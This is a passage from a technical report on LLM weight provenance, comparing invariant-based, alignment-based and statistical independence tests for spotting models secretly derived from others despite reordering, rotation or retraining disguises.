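Even in those designs, a developer can scramble a centered signature by reordering the stream's coordinates and moving the gains with them. Swapping the two coordinates in the example gives a cosine of −0.19. Zhang, Xu and Zheng disguised OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, with this kind of reordering, and no output score changed by more than 0.0001. A low centered score therefore doesn't clear a suspect model unless the examiner has first aligned the two residual streams.

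Rotation preserves singular values, but an examiner needs to fold the gains of both models before measuring them, a step that neither the GhostSpec paper nor the SELF paper describes. Folding multiplies both the query and the key matrix by the gains, which changes their product. With gains of 2 and 1, M becomes [4 4; 6 7], and its larger singular value rises from 7.9 to 10.8. An examiner who compared a folded copy with an unfolded original would therefore find a difference unrelated to ancestry.

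The nearest thing to an experiment is a pruning test of SELF, in which Zhang, Xu and Zheng shrank Llama2-7B with SliceGPT. SliceGPT folds the gains, rotates the stream and then deletes part of it. Pruning away a quarter left the model very poor at predicting text, but its distance from the original was still below their threshold of 24. This is encouraging, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the rotation from that of the deletion.

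In the table, "not involved" means the transformation doesn't change the weights being measured. The last column assumes the examiner has folded the gains of both models, and it is based more on algebra than on experiments.

| Measurement | Reordering hidden units | Rescaling hidden units | Invertible maps inside attention heads | Reordering stream coordinates | Rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
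| Cosine of all weights | Fails | Weakened | Weakened | Fails | Fails |
| Singular values of separate attention matrices | Not involved | Not involved | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| HuRef's invariant terms | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| GhostSpec and SELF | Not involved | Not involved | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Centered residual signatures | Survives | Survives | Not involved | Fails until aligned | Fails until aligned |
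| Singular values of the gate matrix | Survives | Not involved | Not involved | Survives | Survives |

### What an invariant discards

The measurements that survive the transformations most easily do so because they discard more information about the model. For example, the query and key matrices of one layer in LLaMA-2 7B hold 33.6 million numbers, but their product has only 4,096 singular values, and countless other matrices have the same singular values.

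Comparing spectra makes it harder to tell unrelated models apart. Two unrelated lists of 16.8 million numbers, the size of a branch product in that model, typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so unrelated models score close to zero on centered signatures. Unrelated spectra don't score near zero in this way, because every spectrum is a list of positive numbers in falling order, and models with similar designs and training can have spectra that fall in similar ways. GhostSpec gave Llama-2-7B and the unrelated OPT-6.7B a similarity of 0.50. With SELF, the most distant relative of Llama2-7B, a heavily pruned model, was at a distance of 23.3, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5.

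The fingerprint from He and colleagues reduces a whole model to eight numbers, and 4 of their 90 pairs of unrelated models scored above 0.9. Two sets of eight random numbers would match that well only about 3 times in 10,000. More likely, the gate matrices of different models change with depth in similar ways. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reduces each weight matrix to one number, which describes how slowly its spectrum tails off, and compares only how the layers rank. This method takes little computation to sort a collection of 499 models, but it seems too coarse to support an accusation against one developer.

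Invariants also leave out parts of the model's history. GhostSpec and SELF measure only attention weights, so their scores don't show where the MLP weights came from. All of these comparisons are symmetric, so a high score suggests that two models share ancestry but doesn't show which came first.

How much the lost detail matters depends on what else the developer did. If the developer only applied function-preserving transformations that also preserve singular values, thousands of these values will match the original model's up to rounding, too many to plausibly be a coincidence. If the values differ by more than rounding can explain, the examiner can rule out those transformations as the only change, but the model could still be a descendant that was trained further. After further training, even a true descendant matches only roughly, so the examiner has to find out how closely unrelated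 models match.

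## Aligning two models to undo a transformation

An examiner can also try to work out which transformation the developer applied and reverse it. If this succeeds, the examiner can compare the two models weight by weight, keeping the detail that an invariant discards. However, searching for the right alignment takes longer than computing an invariant. On small GPT-2 models, Thakur and Khoury needed 5 milliseconds to compute their invariant signatures and 388 milliseconds for a comparison that searches for an alignment. The difference hardly matters in a case against one developer, but it would in a survey of a million models.

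### Canonical forms

The simplest way to reverse a disguise is to put both models into a *canonical form*, one standard representative from each orbit. All disguised copies of a model then become identical. For ReLU networks, the procedure in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) rescales each hidden unit so that its weights have a standard length, and sorts the units by their first weight. The table applies this procedure to the two-unit network from earlier, which computes 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂), and to its disguised copy.

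| Network | Incoming weights and bias | Length | After rescaling to length 1 | New outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unit 1 | 2, −1, 1 | 2.45 | 0.82, −0.41, 0.41 | 7.35 |
| Original, unit 2 | −1, 3, 0 | 3.16 | −0.32, 0.95, 0 | 6.32 |
| Disguised, unit 1 | −0.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.58 | −0.32, 0.95, 0 | 6.32 |
| Disguised, unit 2 | 20, −10, 10 | 24.49 | 0.82, −0.41, 0.41 | 7.35 |

Sorting on the first rescaled weight puts the unit with −0.32 first in both networks, and they now match exactly.

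Other rules would also work. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) picks the scales that minimize the total size of the weights. A proof in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts units by their biases, though many language models don't have biases.

Fixing the scales is safe because a small change in the weights changes a unit's length only slightly. Sorting is fragile because a small change can reorder the units. If the sorting values of the 11,008 hidden units in a LLaMA-2 7B block are spread evenly, neighbours differ by less than 0.01% of the range. Fine-tuning that shifts each value by 0.1% of the range could move a unit past about ten others, and a position-by-position comparison would then compare unrelated units. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an image classifier. When the units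 of one layer were ranked by the size of their weights, the closest two differed by about 0.00001, and rounding the weights scrambled the ranking before it reduced the model's accuracy.

A rotated residual stream poses the same problem. An examiner could choose standard axes along the directions in which the token embeddings vary most, but where two directions have nearly equal variation, a little training can swap or mix them. Canonical forms therefore work best on copies that nobody has trained further. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) removes the scales exactly but aligns every network to a common reference network instead of sorting.

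### Matching units to a reference

To align two models, the examiner scores every unit of one against every unit of the other and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Picking the best partner for each unit separately can assign the same partner to two units. Suppose unit 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with unit A and 0.8 with unit B, while unit 2 has 0.85 with A and 0.1 with B. Both units score highest with A, but the best pairing matches unit 1 with B and unit 2 with A, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the reverse. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of units.

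*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) aligns models in order to merge them. It matches units either by their activations on the same data, which lets each layer be solved separately, or by their weights, which requires no data. When matching by weights, the layers' matches depend on each other, because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs. The paper proves that finding the best weight match for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with three or more weight matrices. Its practical method solves one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. This usually took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but it can settle on a match that isn't the best.

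After matching two image classifiers trained from different random initializations, they could average them without raising the loss, so an examiner can't infer shared ancestry from a good match alone. Stanford researchers later developed a test that calculates how well unrelated models match.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues had a task closer to the examiner's, restoring the order of units in a model that someone had shuffled and then altered. They matched each original unit to the one with the highest cosine similarity, without the Hungarian algorithm. Across nine vision models, they put every unit back in place after further training up to a tenth as long as the original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits ruined several of the models, but they still recovered the whole order in seven of the nine. Their method did worst on the object detector YOLOv5, where random noise as large as the typical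 variation in the weights cut the recovery rate to 76% but also seriously damaged the model.

A cosine ignores length, so it stays the same when a unit is rescaled. This helps with finding the unit's partner, but it also means a cosine of 1 doesn't prove that the unit is unchanged. De Sousa Trias and colleagues stretched some units without compensating in the next layer, and the model stopped detecting pedestrians although every cosine stayed at 1. They recommend comparing lengths as well.

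All these cosines are valid only if the two units receive their inputs in the same coordinates. If the developer has reordered or rotated the residual stream, the examiner must undo that before computing them.

### Recovering the stream's coordinates from shared tokens

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the embeddings because each embedding vector belongs to a known token. The vector for "take" in one model corresponds to the vector for "take" in the other, whatever the developer did to the coordinates. If the tokenizers differ, the method uses only the tokens they share. It needs at least as many shared tokens as the residual stream has coordinates.

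Let E and E′ hold the two models' embeddings of the shared tokens, one row per token. If the second model is a copy whose stream has been transformed by an orthogonal matrix U (a rotation, a reflection or a reordering), then E′ = EUᵀ. Multiplying out gives

E′ᵀE = U(EᵀE).

The matrix EᵀE is symmetric and only stretches space. Every invertible matrix has a unique *polar decomposition* into an orthogonal factor and a stretch of this kind, so the orthogonal factor of E′ᵀE is U.

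For example, three tokens might have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) in one model, and the same embeddings with the two coordinates swapped in a copy. E′ᵀE is then [1 5; 2 1], which equals the swap matrix [0 1; 1 0] times [2 1; 1 5].

Further training makes E′ differ from EUᵀ, and the orthogonal factor, written Ũ, is then the least-squares estimate of U. The Hungarian algorithm finds the reordering closest to Ũ. A reordering is a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column, and the closest one maximizes the trace of PŨᵀ. This trace is the sum of d entries of Ũ, one from each row and column, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. It reaches its maximum of d when the copy differs only by a reordering. If the developer did not change the coordinates, the best P is the identity.

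### How large a trace is convincing

To turn the trace into a p-value, Zhang and Goldstein assume that, for unrelated models, every orthogonal matrix is equally likely to appear as Ũ. They prove that this holds when one model's embeddings are independent Gaussian numbers, as they typically are at random initialization.

For any permutation fixed in advance, the trace is then close to a standard normal variable, however wide the model. With d = 4,096, it adds up 4,096 entries of typical size 1/64 and random sign, which mostly cancel. The chance that it exceeds c shrinks roughly as exp(−c²/2). But the examiner chose the best of d! permutations, and has to multiply by that number:

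p ≤ d! × exp(−trace²/2)

For d = 4,096, d! is about e to the power 29,979, so the bound means nothing until half the squared trace exceeds 29,979.

| Trace | Share of the maximum | Bound on the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5.9% | Above 1, so no evidence |
| 245 | 6.0% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 250 | 6.1% | 10⁻⁵⁵² |
| 410 | 10.0% | About 10⁻²³'⁵⁰⁰ |

Unrelated models come fairly close to a trace of 6% of the maximum by chance, because the search always finds the permutation that gives the highest trace. In a random orthogonal matrix of this size, the largest entry in a row is typically about 3.6 times 1/64. Adding up the largest entry from every row would give roughly 230, and no permutation can give a higher trace than that sum.

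The formula isn't reliable at the threshold. Zhang and Goldstein drop a constant factor for simplicity, and the theorem in their appendix gives the rate of decay only in the limit of very wide models. At a trace of 245, a 1% error in the exponent would change the result by a factor of 10¹³⁰. An examiner should therefore treat such a case as borderline, whatever p-value the formula gives. Related models usually have a trace well above the threshold, and Zhang and Goldstein give 40% of the maximum as an example.

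### Why training leaves the coordinates in place

Zhang and Goldstein argue that a descendant's coordinates don't drift even during long training, because every model in an orbit computes the same function and so has the same loss. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is zero along the orbit.

Suppose the loss depends only on the length of a vector (x, y), so the orbits are circles, and is lowest at length 10. Gradient descent moves straight outwards from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and from (4, −3) to (8, −6). Both end points have the same loss, and the starting point alone determines the angle of each. In a model whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, the random initialization sets about 8.4 million such angles, and a fine-tuned copy inherits them.

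The zero gradient is exact for any continuous family of function-preserving transformations. To conclude that the model keeps its position, Zhang and Goldstein also assume exact arithmetic and an optimizer that treats all directions alike. They count ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, and the newer Muon and Adam-mini among such optimizers.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, doesn't qualify. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the result depends on the choice of axes. In the example, an idealized version that moves both coordinates at the same speed would go from (3, 4) to about (6.55, 7.55), turning the vector by 4 degrees. Zhang and Goldstein expect AdamW to follow the gradient closely enough in practice, and report very strong matches even after trillions of tokens of further training.

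The argument has two other gaps. First, it leaves out the learned normalization gains, which interfere with rotations. Second, a path can be at right angles to the orbit at every moment and still end up displaced along it, much as a falling cat can turn over without any angular momentum. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect little drift, but experiments are needed to measure it.

In one such experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million weights, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets (general web text and mathematics). Models with the same seed matched clearly despite their different data. Models with different seeds showed no significant match even when they had the same data, although their attention matrices had some similar block patterns. This supports the view that the test detects shared initial weights and not similar training,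 but the experiment included only two pairs of models with the same seed and four with different seeds, all of them small.

### From the embeddings to the other layers

A significant result from the embeddings is enough to show ancestry. An examiner who wants to know what the developer did, or who found nothing in the embeddings, goes on to the other matrices. The permutation P serves as the estimate of U if it was significant, and Ũ does otherwise. This puts both residual streams in the same coordinates, and three steps remain:

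1. Pair the layers. The examiner takes one matrix, such as the value matrix, from every layer of both models, and repeats the polar decomposition, the permutation search and the p-value for each combination. The best pairing that keeps the layers in order shows which layer came from which.
2. Compare the attention matrices of paired layers in the same way, which gives the changes made to the queries and keys.
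3. Find the reordering of the MLP's hidden units from the gate, up and down matrices, or from the up matrix alone to save time.

The layer pairing can reveal how a developer built a model. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhang and Goldstein traced the smaller model's 16 layers to layers 0 to 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 and 29 to 31 of the larger one. They also found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's developers had reported.

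Folding the normalization gains into the neighbouring matrices matters here, but it does not affect the first test because it leaves the input embeddings unchanged. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) folds the gains first, then estimates the rotation from the embeddings and matches the attention heads by solving an assignment problem.

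None of this shows which model came first, and Zhang and Goldstein say that their method can't yet reconstruct family trees. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a way to tell which came first using a third related model. Suppose a parent has two children, and fine-tuning moved them equally far in unrelated directions. The weight differences from the parent to the two children are at right angles, but those from one child to the parent and to the sibling are only 45 degrees apart, because both include undoing that child's own training. The examiner has to align all three models before subtracting their weights.

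### Results on LeaFBench and altered models

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, which SELF also used. It has 149 model instances, some of which share weights and differ only in their prompts or sampling settings. Comparing each instance with 13 possible source models gives 1,937 pairs. Zhang and Goldstein compared their result with those of four earlier methods. PDF compares statistics of the weights, REEF compares the values inside the models as they run, and Gradient compares their gradients.

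| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| PDF | 0.995 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| REEF | 0.896 | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | 0.798 | 81.2% | 37.4% |

The perfect score is a small improvement over PDF and HuRef, whose AUROC was below 1.0 for only one of the 13 sources, a version of TinyLlama-1.1B. The size of the gap in p-values is more impressive, because any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵'¹⁰⁵ would have given the same verdicts. The examiner therefore doesn't need to tune the threshold on known cases. However, LeaFBench alters models by fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation, and includes no function-preserving disguise.

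Zhang and Goldstein tested two deliberate changes. In one, they added random noise as large as the embeddings' typical values to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B. The trace stayed at 99.8% of its maximum, while the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing.

In a second, harder test, they discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, switched to a different tokenizer, and trained the model with new embeddings that started at zero. After 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5 out of 896 and not significant. After 3.28 billion tokens it was 179.6, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and by 4.82 billion all 896 coordinates matched. The new embeddings inherited nothing directly, but the old layers were still fitted to input in the old coordinates, so training pushed the new embeddings into them.

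### Combinations that may escape

Zhang and Goldstein prove that reordering the stream and multiplying the embeddings by a positive number don't affect the trace. They warn that their current method may miss other combinations of transformations, and that their list omits changes that preserve the function only for particular weights.

A general rotation of the stream is the most important case. The polar decomposition still recovers the rotation, but it isn't close to any permutation, so the trace is no higher than for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that an insignificant result from the embeddings doesn't rule out ancestry. The evidence then has to come from the other layers, where the developer can also put an arbitrary invertible map between the value and output matrices, which the method isn't guaranteed to recover. For queries and keys, the method allows only sign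 changes within a head, but in many models with rotary position encoding the developer can also rotate and rescale each coordinate pair. Neither of the two tests of deliberate changes included a rotated model.

An examiner can partly fill this gap by checking how well the recovered rotation fits. If the developer only rotated the model, EŨᵀ will equal E′ up to rounding. Further training loosens the fit. Independently trained models also learn similar relations between words, so the examiner needs a null set to judge a looser fit.

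The permutation search should also allow for changes of sign. Negating every coordinate of the stream preserves the function but turns Ũ into −1 times the identity, and the highest trace any permutation of that matrix can reach is zero. Searching on the absolute values of the entries solves this, but it multiplies the number of candidates by 2^d. For d = 4,096, this raises the required trace from 245 to about 256.

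## Testing whether two models share an initialization

Zhang and Goldstein's p-values depend on an assumption about what the embeddings of unrelated models look like. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by comparing the suspect with shuffled copies of the reference model.

### What counts as independent

The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random initializations. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random and everything else, including the data and the order of the batches, as fixed. Two models initialized separately therefore count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other's outputs. A very low p-value is strong evidence against the claim "we trained this model from scratch", but a high p-value doesn't rule out undisclosed distillation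 from the other model.

These tests concern only whether two models started from the same weights. Two developers who ran the same public code with the same random seed could start from identical weights, and a test could then link their models even though neither copied the other.

### Shuffled copies as a null set

Initialization draws the weights of every hidden unit in an MLP block from the same distribution, so no position in the list of units is special. Ordinary training preserves this symmetry, because shuffling the units before training on the same data would produce the same final model with its units shuffled in the same way. Every order of the trained units was therefore as likely as the one that occurred. Statisticians call units with this property *exchangeable*.

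An examiner can build a null set without training any models by making 99 shuffled copies of the reference model. They then measure how similar the suspect is to each copy and to the original, and rank the 100 results. If the suspect is unrelated, the original is equally likely to take any rank, so it has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If it ranks first, the p-value is 0.01.

This holds for any measure of similarity and any training data. Shared data may lead two models to learn similar units, but it doesn't make unit 57 of one model more likely to resemble unit 57 of the other than any other unit. The guarantee also holds under distillation. A student's weights depend on its teacher's outputs, but shuffling the teacher's hidden units leaves those outputs unchanged, so the student can't learn the order of the units from the outputs. A student that also learned to copy the teacher's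 hidden units one by one would be an exception.

The conditions apply only to the reference model, so its owner doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. The training algorithm must treat all hidden units alike, as plain gradient descent and Adam do. AdamW also meets this condition because it applies the same rule to every weight, even though its dependence on the choice of axes weakened Zhang and Goldstein's argument. An algorithm that set each unit's learning rate based on its position would violate it.

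### Smaller p-values from matching and Fisher's method

With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a measure whose distribution for unrelated models is already known. They find the best one-to-one matching between the hidden units of the two models, then use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, to measure how well the matching preserves the original order. The correlation is 1 if every unit matches the unit in the same position, and near 0 for unrelated models, because their matching is a random order. In this report, *order test* refers to this procedure.

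In a block with 11,008 units, chance correlations are typically about 0.01 in size, so a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million. The examiner can match units by their weights in the up matrix or by their activations on the same input.

Each block gives its own p-value. A shuffle in one block doesn't affect the order in another, so these p-values are independent when the models are unrelated, and *Fisher's method* can combine them. It adds up their logarithms and calculates how often unrelated models would give a total that extreme. If each of 32 blocks had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be less than 2 in 100 million.

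An exact p-value also lets the examiner set the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Extremely small p-values are less exact than they look because the standard formula for converting a Spearman correlation into a p-value is an approximation.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B design, which gave them 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Both versions of the order test gave every related pair a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could handle. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

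The paper also used shuffled copies to test the plain distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had rejected this distance as unreliable because some related models lie further apart than unrelated ones. But when ranked against 99 shuffled copies, it gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible, for the related pairs listed in the paper's main results. Comparing the models' outputs worked less well, since by that measure Llama-2-7B was closer to the unrelated Amber than to CodeLlama, which was trained from it.

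Among larger models, the test linked Llama-2-70B to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, again with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. It gave p-values of 0.57 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B.

### What one reordering does

The guarantee protects unrelated developers from false accusations, but it doesn't ensure that the test finds descendants. If the suspect's developer fine-tunes a copy and then shuffles its hidden units, the matching can still find the right partner for every unit. But the partners are now in random order, so the correlation is near zero, as it would be for an unrelated model.

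Zhu and colleagues' solution relies on the gated MLP, which multiplies each unit's gate value by its up value, so any reordering has to move the unit's gate and up weights together. In the *gate–up test*, the examiner matches the two models' units by their gate activations, matches them again by their up activations, and calculates the correlation between the two matchings.

The table shows made-up matchings for a block with five units. Each list gives the suspect model's matching units for the reference model's units 1 to 5.

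| Suspect | Partners by gate | Partners by up | Order test: up partners against original order | Gate–up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then shuffled | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated model | 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Using activations instead of weights also handles a rotated residual stream, because the rotation has canceled out by the time the gate and up values are computed. The next table shows Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2-7B with ordinary and disguised models. The disguise included reordering hidden units, rotating the residual stream and replacing the normalization gains.

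| Compared with Llama-2-7B | HuRef similarities | Order test (weights) | Gate–up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, a descendant | 0.99 to 1.00 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| LLaMA-7B, unrelated | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat, unrelated | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.52 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna, disguised | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.69 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

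HuRef's terms failed here because the gains had been replaced. The algebra implies that the terms would work again if the examiner first folded the gains of both models. Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo the rotation by finding the rotation that best mapped one model's weights onto the other's, but this also aligned unrelated models.

The gate–up test can fail if a developer rescales a unit's up weights by a negative factor. This reverses the sign of the unit's up activations, so true partners get a cosine near −1 and are not matched. Matching on the absolute value of the cosine should fix this.

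### Why the gate–up result is only empirically a p-value

Shuffling the reference model moves its gate and up matchings together and leaves their correlation unchanged. The gate–up test is therefore robust to shuffling, but shuffled copies can't serve as a baseline for the scores of unrelated models. Unrelated models could, in principle, score high. If both learned a unit that responds to closing brackets, for example, those units might match by both gate and up.

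The evidence that this rarely happens comes from experiments. Across the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But 141 results are too few to show how often unrelated models get a p-value below one in a million. By Zhu and colleagues' count, the 21 models come from only six base models, so many of these pairs repeat nearly the same comparison.

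For a harder case, they trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo design on the same dataset, changing only the initialization and the data order. The table shows the results at four points in training.

| Training tokens | Order test (weights) | Order test (activations) | Gate–up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
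| 18 billion | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tests produced no false positives, and one value of 0.03 is unsurprising among this many results. But each gate–up value is lower than the one before, as would happen if similar training gradually made the two matchings agree. Four unrelated numbers would be in decreasing order 1 time in 24, so the decline may well be chance. The run ended at less than 1% of Llama 2's training budget, and a longer run would be a better test.

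### Finding which layers came from where

An examiner can also apply the gate–up test to every pair of blocks in two models, which Zhu and colleagues call *localized testing*. It works even when the blocks have different widths, because the examiner can pad the shorter list of units with zeros.

Llama-3.2-3B, like the 1B model, is a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Using a threshold of 10⁻⁴, Zhu and colleagues found a source for each of the smaller model's 28 blocks. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth block in that stretch. They compared 896 pairs of blocks, so if the scores behave like p-values, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches. The unit matching also suggested that the 8,192 units Meta kept in the first block were spread throughout the original 14,336.

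For Llama-3.2-1B, the test placed 13 of the 16 blocks. Zhang and Goldstein placed all 16 with their own method, and the two sets of results agree on those 13.

Some models have only certain parts taken from another model, and a single score for the whole model would not show which parts. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, is a hybrid design with some layers taken from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues applied the order test to individual matrices near the start of both models. The p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the embeddings and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the first block's query matrix, but 0.52 for its gate matrix and 0.72 for its up matrix.

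The MLPs in older models such as GPT-2 have no gate, so Zhu and colleagues trained a gated MLP to imitate the ordinary MLP in each model and compared the two imitations. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned descendant, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its unrelated predecessor.

### Retraining a layer from scratch

No one can list every function-preserving transformation, so Zhu and colleagues simulated what they call a "strong-ish" adversary. They replaced an MLP block in Vicuna with a randomly initialized one twice as wide, and trained the new block on random vectors to reproduce the original block's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 blocks, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

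The gate–up test still linked every retrained block to the corresponding block of Llama-2-7B. The highest p-value was about 10⁻²⁶, for block 31, where the imitation was poor. All the others were 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or lower.

This result is impressive, but it complicates the interpretation, because the new blocks inherited no weights and so should count as independent under the null hypothesis. Apparently, reproducing a block's function closely enough on inputs from every direction forces the new hidden units to resemble the old ones, which fits the completeness theorems for simpler networks. A low score for one block therefore shows that it came from the parent's block by either copying or close imitation.

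The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer replaces the whole model. A student that learns only from a teacher's final outputs doesn't have to reproduce any particular block.

### Fingerprints of the random seed

Other work looks for traces of the initialization in how a model responds to random input. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong et al., 2026) found that untrained transformers already favour certain tokens. In one GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion random weights, a single token was the top prediction for 10.2% of random sequences, compared with about 0.002% if predictions were spread evenly over the vocabulary. With a different seed, the model favoured a different token.

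Li and colleagues trace the bias partly to activation functions such as GELU, which pass positive inputs and mostly suppress negative ones. Hidden units therefore have a positive average output, so the MLP adds a similar vector to the residual stream whatever the input. The random weights determine that vector's direction. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over positions. The bias was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of sequences.

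Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, use what remains of this bias after training. Their test has three steps:

1. Feed both models the same random vectors in place of token embeddings, and find the output coordinates with the lowest average values in each model.
2. For every coordinate on both lists, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
3. Check whether these correlations are higher than those from random numbers, with a threshold of 0.01.

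Researchers trained four small Llama-style models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order. A test using the final hidden layer matched each trained model to its own initialization, with p-values from 0.003 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reported mismatched pairs had p-values between 0.035 and 0.49. The trace of the initialization is faint, as token preferences tracked during training had an average correlation of only about 0.006 with those of the initial model.

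Inherited training leaves a much stronger signal than a shared initialization. Tong and colleagues took the model from seed 1000, which had the weakest match with its initialization of the four, and trained it further on computer code. The resulting model matched the one it started from with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹. The test's success on descendants of public models therefore comes more from shared trained weights than from a shared seed. Even this signal fades with enough further training. For CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion further tokens, the test gave a p-value of 0.002 against Llama-2-7B, while the order test gave about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for the same pair.

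The test also treats the correlations at different coordinates as independent observations, although they come from the same two models and the same inputs. If the coordinates tend to move together, the true p-values are higher than the calculated ones. Li and colleagues' revised version selects the highest coordinates instead of the lowest and repeats this selection on random numbers to build the null set, but those random numbers are still independent of each other.

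Reordering hidden units doesn't affect SeedPrints because it leaves a block's outputs unchanged. Rotating or reordering the residual stream should break it, since the same random vector would then represent something different in each model. The examiner would have to align the streams first. Tong and colleagues' robustness tests cover fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation, but not this kind of disguise. The distilled models were as easy to identify as the rest, which suggests that they started from the source model's weights, since a freshly initialized student would have its own seed.

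Seeds also affect the text that models write. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell which model had produced a text even when the models had identical training data, and random seeds were among the causes of the differences. These differences help to identify a known model, but they don't show whether a new model descends from it.

An examiner who also knows the order in which the reference model saw its training data can test whether another model was trained independently, and get an exact p-value without comparing weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes such tests. They use the suspect's outputs, so function-preserving transformations don't affect the result. They require either a lot of text from the suspect or retraining several models. A developer who won't release the full training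 data could still disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

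## False matches and what they teach about thresholds

The order test gives an exact p-value, but most similarity scores don't. In two public accusations of copying, the accusers announced a striking number before anyone had established how high unrelated models can score.

### The Solar Open dispute

In December 2025, the South Korean startup Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government-backed project that required companies to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar descended from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko cited a similarity of up to 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

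These parameters are the normalization gains, which usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even when their patterns differ, so their cosine similarity is high.

Suppose one model has the gains (0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0) and another has (1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives 4.00, and the squares of each list add up to 4.08, so the cosine is 4.00/4.08, or 0.98. Subtracting the mean of 1 leaves (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2), whose cosine, the Pearson correlation of the original lists, is 0. In general, two unrelated lists with mean m and standard deviation s have a cosine of about 1/(1 + s²/m²). This is 0.99 when the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, and 0.95 when it is 23%.

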